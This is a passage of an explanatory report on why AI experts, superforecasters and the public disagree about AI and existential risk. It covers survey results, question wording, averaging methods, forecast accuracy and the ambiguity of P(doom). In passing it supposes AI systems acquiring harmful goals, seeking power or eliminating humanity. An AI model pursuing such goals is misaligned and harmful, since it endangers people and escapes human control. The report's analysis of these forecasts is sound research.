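The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that forecasts of different risks were highly correlated, so people who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe from all causes by 2100 at 20% and of extinction from all causes at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

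In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratios between their estimates were similar for the two subjects. A commenter under the announcement pointed out that experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, while superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The experts' estimate is 7.4 times as high, and the ratio for AI is 7.9. So part of their disagreement about AI probably has little to do with AI.

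In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested that beliefs about how fragile the world is could explain the correlation between concerns about different risks. Someone who expects governments to handle emergencies badly has a reason to worry about pandemics, nuclear crises and AI. The way the experts were recruited could also explain the correlation, if many of them came from a community that worries about all three.

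### AI experts and the American public

The second comparison comes from two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of a nationally representative sample of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts living in the country. The adults answered in August 2024, and the experts answered between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as research.

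| Share who say that over the next 20 years… | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 15% | 35% |
| AI's effect on how people do their jobs will be positive | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans happier | 22% | 6% |

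Among the experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, and 15% thought the opposite. Among the public, 24% expected a benefit, 43% expected harm and 33% were unsure.

These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and Pew let respondents decide what "major harm" meant. About half of the public said AI's effect on the country would be equally good and bad, or that they weren't sure.

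Both groups were pessimistic about AI's effects on politics and news. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected AI to be good for elections, while 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected it to be bad for them. Most people in both groups were also very worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public). The experts expected AI to improve medicine, work and the economy, but not public debate.

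Pew surveyed the public again in February 2026, without a matching sample of experts. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. This is close to the 2024 result, although that question was about "the U.S." instead of "society".

In 2026, 31% of respondents expected a negative effect on their own lives and 23% a positive one. Another 27% said the effect would be equally positive and negative, an answer the 2024 question didn't offer. The fall in negative answers from 43% in 2024 to 31% in 2026 therefore doesn't show that people became less worried.

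### Time and familiarity

The evidence gives little support to the idea that superforecasters would worry more if they knew the arguments better, or that the public would worry less if it knew the technology better.

Some participants in the 2022 tournament described their discussions as thin. They mostly exchanged written comments with about a dozen near-anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. Few people changed their minds. More time might not have changed this, since the two sides hardly moved closer in FRI's 2023 project either, even though the median skeptic spent 80 hours on it.

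Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, but nobody has tried it, and many of the concerned participants had been working on AI risk before the project began. Eighty hours is a long time for a survey, so the project is good evidence against the idea that skeptics simply hadn't heard the arguments. It is weaker evidence about what years of working on the problem would do.

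Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people in both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. This may be sensible, because when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, it suggests that something surprising has happened. The finding also means that a stranger's argument may count for less than a colleague's, even if the stranger explains it at length.

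The public has quickly become more familiar with AI without becoming more hopeful about it. In 2024, 98% of the experts Pew surveyed had used a chatbot, compared with a third of US adults. By 2026 about half of adults used one, but their view of AI's effect on society was no better. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting a negative effect on society. Using chatbots could still make individuals more optimistic if other influences, such as news about job losses, offset the effect, but inexperience can't be the main reason for the public's pessimism.

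### Who chooses the field, and who joins the study

People who expect AI to do good are probably more likely to work in the field, and those who work in it stand to gain from its success. This could explain much of the optimism among Pew's experts. Pew didn't weight the experts' answers because no reliable figures exist for the makeup of the profession, so the results describe only the people who replied.

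Part of this selection can be measured. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about:

(63% + 36%) / 2 = 49.5%

That is still nearly three times the public's 17%, so the shortage of women explains only about 6 points of the 39-percentage-point gap between the groups.

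Selection probably worked in the other direction in the 2022 tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to another passage that commenters quoted from FRI's full report. Many effective altruists regard AI as one of the greatest dangers humanity faces. Experts also dropped out more often (51% versus 19%). One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon die out. This is plausible but untested, and those who left may just have been too busy to continue.

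Pew's experts were more hopeful than the public, while FRI's were more worried than superforecasters. These results are compatible, since many researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were both hopeful and worried. But a headline about what "AI experts" believe could be cheerful or alarming, depending on the question and on which group of experts the journalist chose.

### How soon powerful AI arrives

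Experts would see more danger before 2100 if they expected powerful AI decades earlier than superforecasters did. Their timelines did differ somewhat in 2022. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. But on most shorter-term questions, the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers.

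After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. For this question, it defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as much.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
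| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The top row differs slightly from the tournament's main results because it covers only people who answered the follow-up survey.

Superforecasters' estimates of the risk were more than four times as high once they assumed that AGI would come, and the ratio between the groups narrowed, but the wording of the question may explain much of the increase. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" and didn't specify that AI had to cause it. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1% in the main tournament, so if they read the question literally, the assumption about AGI may have made little difference to their answers.

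The 2023 study is a firmer test because skeptics and concerned participants agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people in every relevant area. The speed of AI progress therefore matters, but mostly after AI has matched humans at most intellectual work.

### Slow change and long arguments

Forecasters often start with how frequently similar events happened in the past, then adjust for the current case. The 2023 participants started from different comparisons. Many skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity look very unlikely. The concerned group looked at what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. On most continents, for example, many large mammals died out after humans appeared.

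Both comparisons have weaknesses. Slow change in the past is poor evidence about a technology that might speed up research. The comparison with mammoths leaves out that people design AI and can test it first. The choice of comparison did affect at least one forecast. One concerned participant lowered theirs after learning more about how often other species had died out following the arrival of humans.

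The groups also disagreed about how far to trust theory. An argument for extinction needs several steps, and small disagreements about each one multiply. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives in time, a 20% chance that it then has goals that could lead to extinction, and a 25% chance that society fails to stop it:

0.60 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 3%

A superforecaster who halves each figure gets:

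0.30 × 0.10 × 0.125 ≈ 0.38%

The numbers for the separate steps are invented, but the results match the two groups' medians for 2100. Two people's results can differ by a factor of eight even when no disagreement on a single step looks large, which may help explain why debating one step at a time changes so little.

Skeptics tended to doubt that arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting. They were more willing to respond to demonstrations, such as a real AI system seeking power in harmful ways. But waiting for a demonstration could be dangerous if the first convincing one left no chance to respond. In the tournament, some teams argued that AI might need to succeed only once, while others pointed to practical obstacles, such as the resources needed to hunt down millions of people in remote places for little gain.

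Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on long-term questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were.

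The overestimate suggests a bias, but the extreme long-term forecasts are weaker evidence of one, because someone who sincerely believes AI will be harmless until it becomes very powerful would make the same pattern of forecasts. Confirmation bias would also affect skeptics, whose very low forecasts for 2100 are just as unlikely to embarrass them.

### Forecasting skill

Another possible explanation is that superforecasters are better at forecasting these outcomes. In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The five AI experts in the top fifth by reciprocal score gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

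However, predicting other people's answers is different from predicting the future. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and many of them may have known one another's views from earlier projects. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers.

Past accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk.

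### Trust in institutions

Rosenberg and colleagues list expectations about society's response as one of the main sources of disagreement between their two groups. Some forecast changes during the project support this. One concerned participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made it more likely that countries would coordinate or slow AI research. Another lowered theirs from 21% to 18% after concluding that the EU and the US might pass useful regulation.

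Members of the tournament's teams disagreed similarly about whether people would let AI run critical systems. Some thought people would refuse because the danger would be obvious. Others thought AI would be so efficient that people would hand over control anyway.

Trust explains much less of the difference between Pew's experts and the public. In 2024, 53% of experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Majorities of both groups were also more worried about too little regulation than too much. A 4-to-9-point difference in distrust is unlikely to account for a 39-point difference in optimism.

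Differences among the experts follow the same pattern. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. But their expectations for the country were fairly similar, with 55% of the university experts and 63% of the company experts expecting a positive effect.

Trust in government also depends on who is governing. Between 2024 and 2026, a period that included a change of president, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. A forecast that relies on this trust could shift after an election even if nothing about AI had changed.

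### Whose expertise bears on which outcome

FRI's 3% figure for extinction is the median estimate from 29 AI experts, a very different group from the thousand conference speakers and authors who answered Pew's survey. Even a perfect sample of "AI experts" would include people with different kinds of knowledge, and no single profession covers every step from a new AI system to a good or terrible future.

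**AI engineers and researchers** know most about what AI systems can do and what might soon become possible, but that doesn't make them reliable about timing. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Technical knowledge also doesn't make them experts on society. In Pew's survey, 62% of AI experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. The experts know more about how well AI can drive, but the number of jobs also depends on the law, the cost of the vehicles and the demand for freight.

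Safety researchers have the most relevant knowledge about whether AI might acquire harmful goals and whether developers would notice. They are also the group for which it is hardest to tell whether that knowledge shaped their views or whether they entered the field because they already held them.

**Economists** know how new technologies spread and how they affect wages and growth. In FRI's survey of economic effects, they thought rapid AI progress was about as likely as AI specialists did, but expected much less growth from it. The economists' knowledge seems more relevant to predicting growth, unless AI differs so much from earlier technologies that their history is a poor guide.

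**Political scientists and historians** study how democracies fail, how long dictatorships last and when governments regulate. LEAP, which produced the forecasts of authoritarian rule, doesn't count them as a separate group. Some of its policy specialists may have trained in political science, but most of the panel has no special knowledge of why governments become authoritarian.

Superforecasters are practised at combining evidence from subjects they don't specialise in, a skill that forecasting humanity's future requires. But their record comes mostly from short-range questions, few of which involved unprecedented events.

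Members of the public know little about how AI works, but they know their own jobs, families and towns, so their answers about whether AI will make their lives better deserve some weight. Public attitudes will also influence which uses of AI people accept.

Conditional forecasts let experts in different fields divide the work. AI researchers could estimate how likely rapid progress is, economists how it would affect incomes, and political scientists how it would affect governments. Each group would have to assume the same scenario. If the economists imagined a better chatbot while the AI researchers imagined a machine that replaces every office worker, their forecasts couldn't be combined.

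## How wording, averaging and past accuracy bear on the numbers

Some differences between surveys come from how researchers ask questions and combine answers, rather than from what people believe. In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% in one answer format and 1 in 15 million in another. Checking forecasts against events could show which estimates to trust, but so far the checks cover only a few years.

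### Percentages and "1 in X"

FRI surveyed members of the public alongside the experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament. The public first gave the probability of extinction from any cause as a percentage, and the median was 5%. In a follow-up survey, FRI showed people from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction, and the median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times as high as the second:

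0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

FRI changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. The examples may have pulled answers the other way, since anyone who thought extinction much less likely than death by lightning had to write a very large number.

Both medians are hard to believe. The second implies that extinction from all causes, including nuclear war, is less likely than a random newborn becoming president. Many respondents probably had only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely, and expressed it as whatever kind of number FRI asked for.

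An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement of the tournament results, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the format had probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is a plausible guess, but it has not been tested.

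Skilled forecasters can also give very different answers to similar questions. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one skeptic answered a series of questions by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that break the risk from AI into steps. The resulting estimate was about a hundredth of the 0.2% the skeptic had given directly. The skeptic explained that the direct estimate was higher partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and using so many digits. They then lowered the direct estimate only to 0.1%.

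The format should matter less for outcomes that people consider fairly likely. Someone who gives flourishing a 38% chance would write "1 in 2.6" in the other format, and seems unlikely to write "1 in a million" instead. Forecasts of the less extreme futures are therefore probably less affected by the format than forecasts of extinction.

### Tasks and occupations

Wording can also change answers about dates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

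An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the 69-year gap. But respondents may have found it hard to ignore adoption when thinking about whole jobs. They may also have pictured something small, such as transcribing a recording, when they read "task", and a surgeon or teacher with many responsibilities when they read "occupation".

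If a job is more than the sum of its tasks, as some people believe, part of the 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the two events. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, including coordinating all the others.

The gap also matters for AI Impacts' question about good and bad outcomes, in which respondents assume that HLMI exists. If AI Impacts had asked them to assume the full automation of labour instead, they might have pictured a world decades later, with more time for safety research and new laws, and given different probabilities.

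### The dispute over the 23%

LEAP's experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid-progress scenario in 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported this vote share as the scenario's probability in a November 2025 white paper, but the two can be very different. For example, someone might expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure the candidate will win the election.

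Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the EA Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, the expert expects 49 of 57 panellists to say so, and if it isn't, the expert still expects 13 of them to choose "rapid". The average number of votes for "rapid" is:

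0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 votes, or 37% of the panel

LEAP scores this question by the square of the error, so the best answer is the average. An expert who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance should therefore have written about 37% (titotal's post gives 35%). An expert who made the same assumptions about the panel but wrote 23% would have to think rapid progress almost impossible, because 13 votes out of 57 is already 23%.

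Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The survey took three and a half pages to present the question, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. Some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted the vote, so the average of 23% mixes the two.

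The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the white paper and its launch post. According to a comment under the post, the corrected text states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI still defended the question. It argued that experts' own probabilities could not be scored objectively because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote produces a clear result. Ezra Karger also argued that asking about the panel separates a stubborn expert's opinion from the likely view of that expert's peers.

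titotal accepted that some questions should be easy to score but thought FRI should also have asked for the experts' own probabilities. A prediction that half the panel will choose "rapid" might come from someone who thinks rapid progress quite likely, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose more or less at random. Karger replied that the white paper's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so the error had little effect on them. That seems right for the paper as a whole, but many readers would have been most interested in the chance of rapid progress.

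FRI's survey of AI's economic effects avoided the problem by asking for probabilities, and its averages for rapid progress were 13% to 18%. The respondents were different, but we would expect lower figures like these if a predicted vote share exaggerates the chance of an unlikely scenario.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. For example, it includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Because FRI presented this scenario as the slowest of the three, panellists may have treated it as a minimum. A member of the FRI team replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, so anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow". The team member added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Panellists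 who disagree that much about current AI may mean very different things when they forecast "slow progress".

FRI's summary of a later LEAP survey, which asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting, has also drawn criticism. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's blog post made the superforecasters sound more confident in AI than the full results did. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is still sensible to read the full results before quoting a summary.

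### Three kinds of average

Researchers have to decide how to combine people's answers to a question. They can use the **median**, or middle answer; the **mean**, which is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people; or the **geometric mean of odds**. For the geometric mean, they first convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With eleven people, they then multiply the eleven odds together, take the eleventh root and convert the result back to a probability.

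Rosenberg and colleagues list every participant's final forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100, so readers can compare the three methods. The eleven skeptics gave 2%, 1.1%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.07%, 0.02%, 0.0001% and 0.0001%.

| Final forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven skeptics | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.06% |
| Skeptics without the highest answer | 0.11% | 0.31% | 0.04% |
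| Skeptics without the two lowest answers | 0.20% | 0.57% | 0.25% |
| All eleven concerned participants | 20% | 23.4% | 19.5% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answers. The answers of the four most worried skeptics make up 90% of the total, and removing one of them lowers the mean by a third. Removing the two lowest answers hardly changes the total, so the mean rises only because the total is divided by fewer people.

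The geometric mean of odds gives much more weight to people who are very confident that something won't happen. Lowering one person's answer from 1% to 0.01% reduces the mean about as much as lowering it from 0.01% to 0.0001%, because both changes divide that person's odds by roughly a hundred. Removing the two skeptics with the lowest estimates therefore quadruples the result. A single answer of exactly 0% would make the mean zero, whatever everyone else answered.

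The geometric mean of odds is also sensitive to typing errors. One of the two skeptics with the lowest forecasts corrected a mistake in their first forecast, which Rosenberg and colleagues list as 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, though the participant remembered it as one in ten million. Without the correction, the geometric mean of odds would have been 0.03% instead of 0.06%, while the median and mean would have stayed the same to two digits.

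The median is resistant to such errors, but it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried respondents are. If the most worried skeptic had answered 90% instead of 2%, the median would still have been 0.12%.

The choice of average has little effect on the concerned group's estimate but a large effect on the ratio between the two groups' estimates. The concerned group's estimate is 167 times the skeptics' with medians, 50 times with means and about 320 times with the geometric mean of odds. The gap in percentage points is a steadier measure of how far apart the groups are, because it stays between 19 and 23 with all three methods.

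Which average to use depends on its purpose. The mean suits someone who thinks one of the eleven skeptics is right but has no idea which, because it gives each of them a one in eleven chance. It is also reasonable for a government preparing for disasters, which shouldn't ignore a few worried people who might be right. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if everyone is estimating the same quantity and their errors are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. The median is sensible for reporting what a typical respondent thinks.

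No average represents a group well when its opinions are split. The median of all 22 participants would be 2.2%, which is close to the views of only two of them, the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group. The mean would be 11.9%, which is also far from most participants' views.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the AI progress that happened. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

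| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI, where both groups underestimated progress, and less accurate on climate technology, where both overestimated it. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

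The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters beat neither rule, although both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

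The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. They would be little help with the long-term outcomes, because flourishing, dictatorship and extinction would all be changes, and a no-change rule would never predict them.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In a more recent test, Epoch AI compared 421 survey respondents' forecasts of AI progress during 2025 with what happened. AI Digest, a website that explains AI, recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, so they expected faster progress and more danger than most AI researchers do.

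| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the score of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
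| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the benchmarks and were within 13 points on two others. They were much less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. Since most long-term outcomes also concern AI's effects on people, this is a reason not to give too much weight to good benchmark forecasts when judging long-term ones.

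The survey's wording may explain some of the error in the revenue forecasts. It gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, far below the actual result.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, so a year of scores gave little evidence of which group was right about the longer term.

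LEAP's early results again suggest that forecasters underestimate AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast for 2030 was clearly too low, but the miss looks dramatic because of just two or three extra problems.

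In spring 2026, LEAP asked panellists to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success, by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left.

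Early results like these tend to make forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast that was too low is proved wrong as soon as AI exceeds it, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline. A fair test of LEAP will need the results of all its questions, including those on which AI progressed less than panellists expected.

### What a good record says about 2100

Even if the 2022 tournament had found a link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, 38 questions over three years would be a weak test. The four AI results in the first table are closer to one test than to four, because they all depended largely on the rapid improvement of large language models. Someone who happened to expect that improvement would have done well on all four.

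The knowledge a forecaster needs also depends on the date being forecast. Knowing a benchmark's current score and how fast it has been rising helps in forecasting next year's score. A forecast of life in 2100 also requires judging how people would govern much more capable AI, whether that AI would have harmful goals and who would receive the wealth it created.

The fact that a catastrophe hasn't happened yet says almost nothing about who is right. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the tournament's median forecasts were 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. Suppose someone thinks each figure equally likely to be right. If 2030 ends without such a catastrophe, the chance that the superforecasters' figure is right becomes:

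0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9965) ≈ 50.1%

Faster AI progress could bring larger benefits as well as greater danger, so underestimating it doesn't show that forecasters were too optimistic about the long term. LEAP's superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, but they used a scale that measures the size of the impact, not whether it will be good or bad.

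## What a single probability of catastrophe leaves out

People often sum up their view of AI's future as one number, their probability of catastrophe. Critics say that this number combines different events under one name, leaves out what a person expects if there is no catastrophe, leaves out timing, and makes people seem to agree more or less than they do. The evidence supports the first two criticisms well. The criticism about timing applies mostly to numbers that people quote without a date, and the one about agreement depends on how one measures disagreement.

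### Several events under one name

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, "doom" usually includes human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, but the exact scenarios vary and there is no standard method for estimating their probability.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two events that are easy to confuse. One is a catastrophe (C), meaning a specified disaster on the scale of a civilisation. The other is an existential outcome (E), in which humanity permanently loses its potential. People might recover from a catastrophe. They might also lose control of their future through gradual changes in institutions, without any catastrophe. The total existential risk therefore has two parts:

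P(E) = P(E with C) + P(E without C)

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, thinks 30% of such catastrophes would do permanent damage, and gives a gradual, permanent loss of control a 4% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

0.10 × 30% + 4% = 7%

This person could honestly report a P(doom) of 10% (the chance of a catastrophe), 7% (the chance of permanent loss of any kind) or 3% (the chance of permanent loss that follows a catastrophe).

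Some people also give a conditional probability without making the condition clear. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an EA Forum post, lists as one possible meaning of the term the chance that people die soon after superintelligence arrives, assuming it does arrive. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely this century could put that chance at 50% and still think extinction is unlikely.

In a 2026 post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins defends the term, arguing that a word with several meanings can still be useful if people specify which one they intend. That is fair, and the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues did specify its meaning. But other people tend to leave out the definition when they quote the number, as Robins's own earlier post shows.

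### How 0.12% was misread

In the earlier post, Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, worked through a list of claims about AI and arrived at a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. He then reduced this figure to take account of other evidence. He wrote that the superforecasters in the 2023 study had "an average P(doom) of just 0.12%", and multiplied his estimate by 0.2 because of it. With his two other adjustments, the result was:

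0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 2.76%

Without the adjustment for superforecasters, it would have been 13.8%.

The 0.12% is the median forecast of eleven skeptics, two of whom were not superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had picked the skeptics because their earlier forecasts of extinction were below 1%, so the figure can't be used to infer what superforecasters in general believe. Robins nevertheless treated the fact that nearly all the superforecasters were skeptics as a finding.

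Peter Wildeford, who took part in the study, objected in the comments that people routinely misinterpret it. He said the question was about literal extinction, and that many skeptics were sympathetic to the idea that AI would be enormously important but didn't think it would kill everyone. He put his own P(doom) at 20% to 30% but literal extinction at less than 5%. Most of his "doom" consisted of scenarios in which people survive, and he thought they might even have nice lives, but lose power over their future.

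Another commenter, Jeroen Willems, pointed out that the study's definition also included unrecoverable collapse, so Wildeford's description was too narrow. His main objection still holds, because the definition left out a takeover or dictatorship that people survive. The two had been using P(doom) for very different futures. Willems had assumed that losing control would lead to extinction anyway, and was surprised that someone's P(doom) could include futures in which people live pleasant lives.

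The skeptics' comments also show that people who give low forecasts can still be concerned about the risk. One skeptic, alias Blake, put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when describing the other group, because Blake was concerned too. Another, alias Gus, gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction. A third thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying the same way they would to a 25% chance.

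The two groups also differed widely over how likely AI was to kill most of humanity, so they did disagree about the risk from AI. The study is good evidence that some careful forecasters consider extinction from AI this century very unlikely, but it gives little reason to think they consider AI safe.

Wildeford also guessed that the skeptics' P(doom) would have risen since 2023, but there is little sign of this among superforecasters in general. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports that the median superforecaster in FRI's survey of May and June 2026 gave a 2.4% chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100. The median in FRI's 2022 tournament was 2.13%. The two groups of superforecasters were not identical, though, and the original skeptics may have changed their minds more.

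### Timing and disagreement

The same study can also produce an alarming headline. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, highlighted the idea that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. The sceptics' median probability of severe harm over that period was about 30%, 250 times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

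For the skeptics, the choice of events accounts for much more of this difference than the choice of dates. When Rosenberg and colleagues kept the 2100 deadline but asked about six bad outcomes instead, the skeptics' figure was about 63 times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years then raised it about fourfold.

Timing matters for decisions. If a 10% risk falls mostly within the next five years, a government has to rely on measures it can introduce quickly, whereas it has time for research and slow negotiations if the same risk is spread over several centuries. Most surveys specify a time frame, but people often omit it when they exchange P(doom) figures in conversation.

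The evidence is mixed on whether a single probability of catastrophe makes people seem further apart than they are. In the 2023 study, asking about a wider set of harms by 2100 reduced the ratio between the groups' forecasts but widened the gap in percentage points.

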